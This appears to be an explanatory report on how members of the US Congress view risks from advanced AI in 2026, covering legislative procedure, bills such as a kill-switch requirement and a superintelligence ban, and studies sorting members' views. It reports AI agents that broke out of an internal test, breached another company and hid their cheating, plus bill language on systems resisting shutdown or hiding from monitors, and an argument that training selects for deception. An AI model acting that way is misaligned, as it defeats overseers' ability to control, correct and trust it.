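# How members of the US Congress see the risks of advanced AI, and whom they listen to before voting

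## How Congress handles a bill on AI, and what is before it

The United States Congress makes federal law through two chambers, the House of Representatives, with 435 voting members, and the Senate, with 100. In 2026 members of both put forward bills on the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One bill would make companies keep a working off switch, and another would permanently ban the most powerful kinds of AI. Congress had passed neither by early December. How members treat such bills depends partly on what they think the technology could do and partly on whom they believe about it: colleagues, staff, scientists, company executives, voters or donors.

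### The terms

Advanced AI risk is the possibility of very large harm from the most capable AI systems. The harm could come from misuse, such as a terrorist designing a virus with an AI system's help, from AI disrupting jobs and institutions faster than people can adapt, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A member of Congress can take one of these risks seriously and dismiss the others.

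Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Both were still theoretical in September 2026, according to *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. That same month, President Donald Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, so a politician who uses the word after that may mean any AI.

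Preemption happens when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can write the federal rule as a floor, which allows stricter state rules, or as a ceiling, which forbids them.

### From sponsor to president

Any member can introduce a bill. The sponsor's staff and the chamber's lawyers draft it, and other members can add their names as cosponsors. In the House, the Speaker then refers the bill to one or more committees according to its subject, so a broad bill may go to many. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which bundles many smaller proposals, went to seven committees, from Science to Ways and Means, each responsible for the parts within its jurisdiction. The narrower AI Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee.

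A committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether a bill gets a hearing and whether it gets a markup, the meeting at which the committee amends the text and votes on whether to advance it. A chair who schedules neither can usually stop the bill without a vote or an explanation. The ranking member, the committee's senior minority-party member, has staff and can call some witnesses but does not set the schedule.

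The difference in power is clearest in investigations. The chair of the House Oversight Committee needs only to consult the ranking member before issuing a subpoena. According to a National Law Review (2026) guide for companies that may face inquiries, this requirement hardly limits the chair. Committee seats also tend to follow the party balance of the whole House.

A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, the Speaker and the other majority leaders choose what comes up, and the Rules Committee, which they dominate, sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. Members can bypass them with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, a majority of the House. Scripps News' *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge* notes that the Senate's majority leader plays a key part in setting the agenda and deciding which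 committees the party's senators sit on. A senator who wants a committee seat therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the leader. Each party also has a whip, who estimates how members will vote and presses those whose votes are in doubt.

Most bills need more than a simple majority in the Senate because debate can continue until 60 senators vote to close it. This lets 41 senators block a bill indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. The main way around it is reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority. Senate rules bar these bills from including anything without a real effect on spending or revenue, so a requirement to keep an off switch would have trouble qualifying. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, named reconciliation as one way to act without Republicans (Smith and Worcester, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back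 Van Hollen challenge*, 2026). He has also promised a long discussion among Democrats about whether to reform or abolish the filibuster (The Korea Times, *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats*, 2026).

Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

Staff do much of the work at every step. Aides in a member's own office read the bill, meet the people who want it passed or stopped, and write a recommendation, often while covering several other subjects. Committee staff work for the chair or the ranking member and negotiate the bill's wording.

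### Who will hold the votes

Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Mike Johnson as Speaker and John Thune as Senate majority leader. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, with the party's largest House majority since 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026) reported that Democrats have 260 House seats after a recount in Minnesota, and that two Louisiana districts vote again on 12 December. CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset* puts the Republicans at 173. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats to 44, counting the independents who sit with them.

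House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for Speaker, and the full House votes on 3 January. House Republicans chose Jim Jordan of Ohio as minority leader. Schumer, also of New York, will become Senate majority leader. He beat Chris Van Hollen of Maryland by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot of Senate Democrats. Brian Schatz of Hawaii will be his whip, and Thune stays on as the Republicans' leader. Most Democrats who are now ranking members hope to become committee chairs. The National Law Review expects Robert Garcia of California to take over Oversight and Jamie Raskin of Maryland to remain the top Democrat on Judiciary.

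If every member votes, Jeffries can lose 42 Democrats on a bill and still reach 218 votes in the House. Schumer needs every Democrat and four Republicans to reach 60 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat on board, supporters would need 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A few Republican senators who have said little about AI may therefore matter more to a bill's passage than several dozen outspoken House Democrats.

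Trump may veto a bill on AI. He has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The article, published on 4 December, found no clear consensus among lawmakers about which ideas could reach a final bill. They also had not agreed on preemption, or on whether the Senate should have a new committee for AI.

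### The main bills

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu (D-Calif.), Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | The largest AI companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the government could order them to | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act | Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.), Greg Casar (D-Texas) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027 |
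| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.), Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) | Independent audits and transparency reports for large developers | Trahan is reworking the text |
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Lieu, Obernolte | Combines more than 20 earlier proposals on standards, research and government use of AI | In seven House committees, with no markup |

Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and their sponsors must start again. All four will therefore lapse on 3 January unless the outgoing Congress acts in its last weeks. Lieu wants it to pass his bill. Whether or not it does, he will hold a more senior position in the next Congress, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported.

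The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would set two tests for coverage. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These thresholds could change, because the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

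Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, to cut off some or all of its users, and to shut it down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Reportable incidents include cases where a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, where it hides its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and where unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Companies would also have to report a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of the phrase, since people may still be able to stop a system that is pursuing an unintended goal.

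After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company would have 60 days to petition a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Civil penalties would run to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

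It is doubtful that the bill would cover the kind of incident that gave it publicity. Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to companies that offer the system in question to others. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another firm's computers is no longer part of a test, but the bill's wording does not settle the question. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably did not have that breach in mind when they wrote the exception.

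**The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act.** Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled this bill on 23 September 2026. Their offices also call it the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the definition includes AI that only matches human performance, it covers what most people call AGI. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), mentions only AI that exceeds human ability. A member who favors that narrower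 ban could still oppose the wider one in the sponsors' summary.

The ban would also cover what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems (the most capable ones) throughout their life and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The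 bill would also commit the United States to seek a ban abroad through agreements and export controls.

Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the ban in the new Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

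Of the other two bills, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As introduced, it would also bar some new state rules. The American Leadership in AI Act is the least contentious of the four, and a member could cosponsor it without having any view on loss of control. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) lists its aims as better AI standards and evaluation, more research infrastructure, wider federal use of AI, and support for workers and small businesses.

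### Why members' beliefs are hard to read

Decades of roll-call votes, which record each member's choice by name, show where members stand on taxes or abortion. Few such votes exist on advanced AI risk, because most AI bills stop long before they reach the floor. In December 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed the Consumer Safety Technology Act, which would set up a pilot program for AI at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, as passed by the House. Nearby entries, such as a bill for a strategy against AI-assisted financial crime, had only been introduced. The House can also pass a bill by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted, and even a recorded vote on such a pilot program would not show whether a member fears losing control of AI.

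When Congress does hold a recorded vote, members may vote for reasons unrelated to the danger of AI. A senator might vote against a safety bill because it overrides her state's laws, or for it because her party leader asked her to.

That leaves speeches, questions at hearings, letters and cosponsorships, which show a member's public position, and this can differ from the member's private belief. Cosponsoring a bill commits a member to little when the committee chair will never schedule it, and some members do it as a favor to the sponsor. Others may worry in private but keep quiet because the president or a donor disagrees. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a silent member may just as well never have thought about the subject.

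## What members have said in public, counted across both chambers

In the first half of 2026, two people separately tried to sort all of Congress by what its members had said in public about AI. Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, found that members divide largely by party. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, Zephaniah Roe, posting as zroe1 (2026), found no party divide in how seriously members take the prospect of AGI. The two measured different things, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

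### Republicans and Democrats on AI in general

Mathur published her results in June 2026. She built a database of public statements and bills and used it to classify members as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Members usually counted as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or spoken skeptically about AI. Her examples were the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state AI rules, and a remark about privacy by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Members who had argued for deregulation to advance AI usually counted as positive. Her example was Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who had written in favor of easier permits for AI infrastructure.

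She found enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress. Her party figures (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and 3 independents) add up to 255, so one of the published numbers must be wrong, though the error is too small to affect the percentages. She then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, and she reclassified some members as a result.

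Among the members she could sort in the final version, nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent in each party took the opposite view. The majorities amount to about 80 Republicans and about 80 Democrats. Those 80 Republicans are only about three in ten of all their party's members.

A positive rating did not mean opposing all regulation. None of the Republicans Mathur talked to did, but most who replied wanted little of it, and many in the party brought up competition with China. Republicans were already doing so in the hearings of 2023, before her database. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, from the center-left tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress, reports that Republicans at those hearings were far more likely to raise China and US competitiveness, and Democrats to raise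 discrimination, misinformation and labor. The parties' concerns therefore already differed while they still cooperated on AI policy. Rep. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who took office in 2023, told NOTUS that much of that cooperation has since "ground to a halt".

### Who takes AGI seriously

zroe1 published the other study about five months earlier, on 16 January 2026, on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed the dangers of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then gave each member separate scores for how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about human extinction, and how far competition with China drives their views. zroe1 plotted these scores against a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is. The study cost a few hundred dollars.

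Claude could not find substantial quotations from 151 members. Of the rest, roughly 20 appeared to take AGI seriously. The post names 21 (ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders), or about 4 percent of Congress.

The parties differ more on extinction. Most of the scores looked like noise, but most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. The study's labels for the 21 members help explain why the parties split evenly on AGI but not on extinction. Six of the ten Republicans cared only or mostly about winning a race with China, compared with one of the ten Democrats. Nine Democrats and Sanders showed at least some concern about safety, compared with four Republicans, one of whom got only a "maybe". On this evidence, Republicans who expected very powerful AI were more likely to fear China building it first than people losing control of it.

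The list is so short that a handful of doubtful entries could change the overall result, and it has some. Rep. Eric Burlison of Missouri is on it for calling AI potentially "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which someone who expects nothing like AGI could also say. Rep. Dan Crenshaw of Texas is included because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. The entry for Rep. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, includes a caveat that she had said very little in public. A stricter reader would have listed fewer than 20 members.

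### Why both results can hold

Mathur recorded members' attitudes to AI and its regulation, while zroe1 recorded their beliefs about what the technology may become. You can't infer much about one from the other. A Republican may believe that companies will soon build AGI, conclude that America has to build it before China does, and therefore oppose regulation. Mathur would count him as positive, and zroe1 would count him as a believer in AGI. A Democrat who is angry about data centers raising her constituents' electricity bills would count as critical in Mathur's study, but she may think superintelligence is science fiction.

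There seem to be many more Democrats like her than Democrats who fear losing control of AI. About 80 were critical in June, while the January list has only ten. Some will have changed their minds in between, but most of the 80 probably had other reasons for their criticism. Rep. Greg Landsman of Ohio, for example, told NOTUS about the concentration of wealth, the cost of data centers, and chatbots that say dangerous things to children.

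These subjects still attracted plenty of attention after the election. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about the technology investigations they plan. Its entries from 25 November to 1 December cover Google's treatment of schools that turn off AI for students, the Department of Homeland Security's use of technology companies' products, and how Nvidia chips reached China. Thirty-seven House Democrats signed a letter about Google's treatment of these schools.

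An advocate who mistakes the party divide over AI for a divide over its dangers could therefore dismiss a Republican who shares her fears or rely on a Democrat who does not.

### The letter of 13 May 2026

Members of both parties have also signed the same letter. On 13 May, 35 House members, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the group. The first news report, Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026), gave 32 signers, but the final text has 35.

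Their immediate concern was Claude Mythos Preview, an AI system made by Anthropic. Their letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had discovered were still unpatched when it announced the system on 7 April. The members wanted a plan for handling large numbers of such discoveries, and controlled access to the tools for people who defend computer systems. They asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

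Most of the letter is about cybersecurity, but the sixth of its seven requests is for a process to monitor sudden jumps in what the most capable AI systems can do. Federal agencies would identify when a system reached a new threshold in breaking into computers, in helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or in AI research. AI research here includes AI helping to develop its own successors, which the members warned could "materially shorten the time government and industry have to respond".

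The members asked agencies to be ready "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", so a signature does not show that a member expects AGI soon, or ever. The letter's list of emergencies to plan for covers stolen models, unauthorized access, foreign copies and releases with weak safeguards. In each case the danger comes from people misusing a system or failing to protect it. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. In the announcement from Rep. Latta's office, *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*, Latta talked about China and other bad actors, and Matsui about protecting hospitals, banks and schools.

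Even so, it shows that members who disagree about regulation can agree on a particular risk. Vince Fong, a California Republican, signed it but also told NOTUS that more regulation now would stifle innovation. Only five of the 35 signers (Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran, Bill Foster, Don Beyer and Raja Krishnamoorthi) were on the January list of members who take AGI seriously. The other 30 may have come to the subject later or signed because they worry about hackers.

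### What sorting by public statements misses

Neither study shows what silent members think, and those members are not necessarily skeptics. zroe1 had too little material on 151 members, and Mathur, which came later, had too little on about 280. Members are unlikely to have said less about AI as the year went on, so the two studies probably used different standards for how much material was enough.

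Members who speak publicly often do so through their staff. Mathur's first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical camp. When she emailed members, their communications staff called and wrote to object that "critical" was too simple. She had classed Dave Min, a California Democrat, as critical because he had said at a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI's challenges. He replied with a statement that also praised the innovation AI was unleashing, and she moved him and others like him to mixed.

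If the dozen were put back, roughly 68 percent of the Democrats would count as critical, almost a mirror image of the Republican figure. Only one Democrat objected to being called positive, and the one Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from mixed to positive. Press offices therefore account for some of the apparent difference between a fairly united Republican Party and a more hesitant Democratic one. The difference may still be real, since a member whose staff rush to soften a label may be just as reluctant to cast a vote that would earn it. But Min's roundtable remark could be closer to what he thinks than the statement his office sent.

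Members' public positions sometimes visibly differ from their private beliefs. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously in September about a researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone: "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but supported a select committee on AI because it would save staff members the time needed to learn the subject. Anyone sorting members by their positions would probably have counted that support as a sign of concern.

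Ambition, by contrast, can make politicians sound more worried than they are. Potential 2028 presidential candidates rushed out AI proposals in September to show that they take the issue seriously, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

zroe1 warned that using a language model to summarize people's beliefs is subjective and noisy, and had checked only some of the scores by hand. The scores also depend on how the instructions were worded. To score highly on extinction, a member had to see AI as a risk to humanity and not just to the United States, so someone terrified of an AI-designed attack on American cities could score low.

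The errors may also differ between the two parties. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a test of this on lawmakers outside Congress. A model rated party press releases on behalf of individual lawmakers, first from a profile built on older material and then from the lawmaker's own speeches on the proposal in question. Agreement between the two ratings differed substantially by party, possibly because conservatives' views vary more or because the model's training data represents the parties unequally. If the same happens with members of Congress, some of the party difference on extinction could come from the model.

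As of December, the biggest weakness of both studies is that they predate the Hugging Face breach in July and the warnings from AI researchers in September.

### From September to November

Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, posted his warning on 8 September. Solender reported that within three days dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* also put the number at "dozens", while The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* reported only "growing numbers". These reporters' impressions of a busy week are good evidence that many more members were talking about the danger than in January, but they do not give a total that can be compared with the earlier studies.

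The members who spoke up also wanted different things. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new regulatory agency, and Moran, who cosponsored the kill switch bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". The groups that made specific requests of House leaders were smaller or belonged to one party. Ten House members from both parties urged the leadership to speed up AI oversight bills already before Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until AI safeguards had passed.

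Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published two weeks after Coxon's post, describes Republican members who dismissed the warnings as a money grab. They seemed to trust the technology but deeply distrust the biggest companies that make it. Such members are hard to classify when the only categories are critical, positive and mixed.

Amram (2026) published the newest tally, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, on 19 November. It grades the members of the next Congress on what they have said about existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. A total of 162 members (42 senators and 120 House members), or about 30 percent of Congress, got an A or a B, the grades for members whose statements take catastrophic risk seriously. Chuck Schumer got a B, and Chris Van Hollen, his challenger for the Senate leadership, got an A.

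Amram's count is about eight times January's list of about 20 names, but the two used different criteria. The January list was of members who take AGI seriously, while a member could earn a B from Amram for worrying about a catastrophe without expecting AGI at all. Amram also graded a different set of members, the Congress that voters chose in November. Some of the increase in concern is probably real, given how many members spoke up in September, but its size can't be worked out from these two counts.

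The Senate number is more reliable than the House number. Claude graded members first, then Amram checked nearly every senator and made a few changes, but he could not check the House as thoroughly. A second tracker, DConAI, covers more AI topics and charts support over time, but Amram thinks it has less human review. He has proposed merging the two projects, and he plans to update his own every week.

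Amram finds his results encouraging and hopes for action in 2027. But a grade of A or B does not commit a senator to any bill, and even if all 42 senators with those grades supported the same one, they would be 18 votes short of the 60 needed to end debate.

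## How the leading members picture the danger

Two members who earn the same grade for taking catastrophe seriously can still vote differently, because they expect the harm to have different causes. Bernie Sanders fears that companies will lose control of their own systems, while Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, talks about an AGI race against China. Members often explain the danger by comparing it to an unsafe toy or to the moon landing, and their choice of comparison tends to suggest a remedy.

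### Sanders and Casar on an unsafe product

In his Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders compared advanced AI to ordinary products that the government already regulates. He said there would be an uproar if a manufacturer sold a toy that killed or injured children, and that a health department would shut down a restaurant whose food made people sick, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams. Greg Casar said the average food truck faces more regulation than cutting-edge AI in a September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

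These comparisons are a better argument for a pause than for a permanent ban. A restaurant can reopen once its kitchen is clean, and inspectors know what causes food poisoning and how to test for it, but there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligent system would obey people. For the ban itself, the two sponsors' announcement compares the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors think no inspection would make superintelligence acceptable, just as none would make a privately owned nuclear weapon acceptable.

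Sanders also said his critics may be right that AI will turn out well without safeguards, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". The strength of that argument depends on what people would give up for safety. A pause would delay some of the benefits to healthcare and scientific research that Sanders told the Senate AI could bring.

Sanders asked senators to rely on experts and not on him. Hindustan Times lists several of the people he cited, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose research led to today's AI. Sanders said Hinton sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. He also told the Senate that most scientists believe AI could soon become smarter than people, but he mostly quoted people who share his worry, which doesn't establish what most scientists believe.

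Sanders tells the public not to believe AI executives when they promise safety, but he quotes Elon Musk and Dario Amodei when they warn of danger. That is reasonable if such warnings hurt their companies, because few people exaggerate the faults of their own product. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted in September that some critics think talk of doom is a form of hype that makes the industry's products look more powerful. If they are right, an executive's warning is weaker evidence than Sanders takes it to be. The objection applies less to Bengio's warnings, because he is an academic.

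Sanders's emphasis has changed a good deal in a year. In a television interview in December 2025, he mostly asked how people would live without jobs, according to Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. His speech of 25 February, printed in full in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was mostly about jobs, billionaires and children. He did raise the loss of human control, and said Hinton had told him personally that there was a real chance of it, but the remedy he proposed was a moratorium on new data centers. A moratorium would have addressed most of his complaints at once by slowing automation, holding down electricity prices and giving governments time to work on safety.

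The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in a March draft from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, put expert warnings of catastrophe first among its findings. In August Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to keep their earlier promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. In September he and Casar announced the ban. By December he was calling AI's effect on the future of the human race his greatest concern, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*. He still raises his earlier complaints, so a colleague who cares only about jobs also has a reason to join him.

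### Beyer and a one in 1,000 chance

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, studies machine learning at George Mason University in his spare time. He has argued that Congress can't ignore the risk of human extinction while thoughtful people such as Hinton worry about it. He said that even if the chance is only one in 1,000, "one in a 1000 happens".

The arithmetic supports Beyer's argument. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one in 1,000 chance of losing all of them amounts, on average, to losing 8 million. Governments spend a lot to prevent much smaller disasters. The argument would hold even if Hinton's estimate were much too high, because that estimate, as Sanders quoted it, is at least 100 times Beyer's figure.

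But Beyer's figure is an illustration. Anyone can attach a small probability to an imagined disaster, and Congress can't prepare for every one. Beyer answers that serious people worry about this one, so a member who doesn't trust their judgment has no reason to accept his conclusion. Someone who fears China could use the same reasoning to say that even a one in 1,000 chance of permanent Chinese domination is too large to ignore, and that slowing American companies would raise it.

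The argument also doesn't show that any particular bill is worth passing. If a pause cut the risk by a tenth, from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average. A member would still have to weigh this against the people who might die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped discover, and the chance that the pause would achieve nothing because other countries kept developing AI.

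Beyer doubts that a pause would work because, as he told the podcast Practical AI in May 2026, you can't pause the entire world. He also mentioned a statement against building superintelligence until people can control it and the public wants it, but did not see how anyone could make it "actionable". He would prefer a new Geneva Convention on AI that includes China and Europe. For the United States, he supports a bill that would make the largest developers disclose more about their systems and test them for safety. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's rule that companies must test drugs before selling them. The comparison overstates the bill's strength, because the agency also judges the results and can refuse to approve a drug, while Beyer said his bill would not set the tests.

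Beyer's worries have changed. In an earlier interview, GZERO Media's *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school*, he named deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs as his short-run concerns. At a business event in late 2024, covered in ARLnow's *Bias, deepfakes and "Skynet"-style risks are among Beyer's AI priorities*, he likened a rogue superintelligence to Skynet, the AI that turns on people in the *Terminator* films. He also said he sometimes felt that his small role on the House AI task force was to keep existential risks in view. By May he was drawing on evolution instead. He said that nobody designed the human brain and that superintelligence may likewise grow out of existing systems, in which case people can't be sure its goals will match their own.

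He has remained enthusiastic about AI throughout. He told the same business audience that it would be the greatest breakthrough in centuries, and MeriTalk quotes him calling himself an "AI optimist".

### Foster and the evolution of deception

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who used neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, at a national laboratory in the 1990s. Some years ago, when he chaired an earlier House task force on AI, his office published an interviewer's account that listed subjects such as jobs, the concentration of wealth and China's advantage in data. More recently he said he had become much more worried over the previous five years, because many of the strategies living things evolve are deceptive and he sees AI algorithms evolving in a similar way.

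A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes fools birds without intending to. Birds ate more of the flies that looked harmless, so the striped ones left more young. Developers also try many versions of an AI system and keep those that score well. If a version that only appears to follow instructions scores as well as one that really does, the developers may keep either, and they won't be able to tell from the scores which they have.

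Foster thinks the early signs are already visible. Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker*, a summary of an interview he gave to the news site FedScoop, quotes him describing what "looks like deceptive behavior" in language models. This careful wording suits the argument, which doesn't require an AI system to be conscious or malicious.

One objection is that developers are more like animal breeders than like nature. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves by choosing the tame ones, and developers can penalize lying whenever they catch it. But a system penalized only for the lies people notice may learn to tell lies they miss. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that flies compete to leave young, while training adjusts one system step by step toward a target. An AI system may deceive people because it learned from human writing, which is full of deceit, and this has little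 to do with survival.

The comparison therefore gives Congress a good reason to pay for tests of deception, but it can't show how common deception will be or whether it will end in disaster. In a recent case that fits Foster's expectation, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, Axios reported. But a system can hide cheating on a task without aiming to escape human control.

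Foster has spoken more clearly in public about the danger than about the remedy. He and Ted Lieu joined an expert meeting where the Federation of American Scientists (2026) looked for "no-regrets" steps, which are worth taking even if the worst fears prove wrong. In the Fox 32 Chicago television segment *Congressman warns AI could pose serious risks to humanity*, he discussed security threats, lost jobs and the need for stronger safeguards.

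### One fear and many bills

Lieu, who has a computer science degree, compares AI so far to the steam engine. He expects it to become "a supersonic jet engine in a few years, with a personality", and has said that it could literally destroy the world. Someone who thinks of AI as an engine would understandably want an off switch, but a switch only helps if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their test in July, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

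Brad Sherman, another California Democrat, is concerned that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives rather than remain a machine. He has pointed out that the Neanderthals fared badly the last time a more intelligent species appeared. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, presents his bill as a response to this risk. The bill would fund research rather than impose a ban. It rests partly on the claim that almost nobody is doing such research, which is an exaggeration, since Anthropic has scientists working on it.

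Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, has said the danger is no longer science fiction. He and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, want the Department of Energy to evaluate the most advanced systems. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

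The proposals differ partly because each assumes something different about companies, governments and the technology.

| Members | Proposal | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI | Other countries stop too, and regulators can recognize a forbidden system |
| Lieu, Moran | Require an off switch | People notice the problem in time, and the system can't get around the switch |
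| Hawley, Blumenthal | Evaluate advanced systems in a federal program | Tests reveal the danger before it causes harm |
| Beyer | Require large developers to disclose and test | Companies choose tests that would find the problem |
| Sherman | Fund research on AI with its own objectives | Researchers find answers before such systems arrive |
| Gottheimer, Lawler | Publish voluntary guidelines | Companies follow them |

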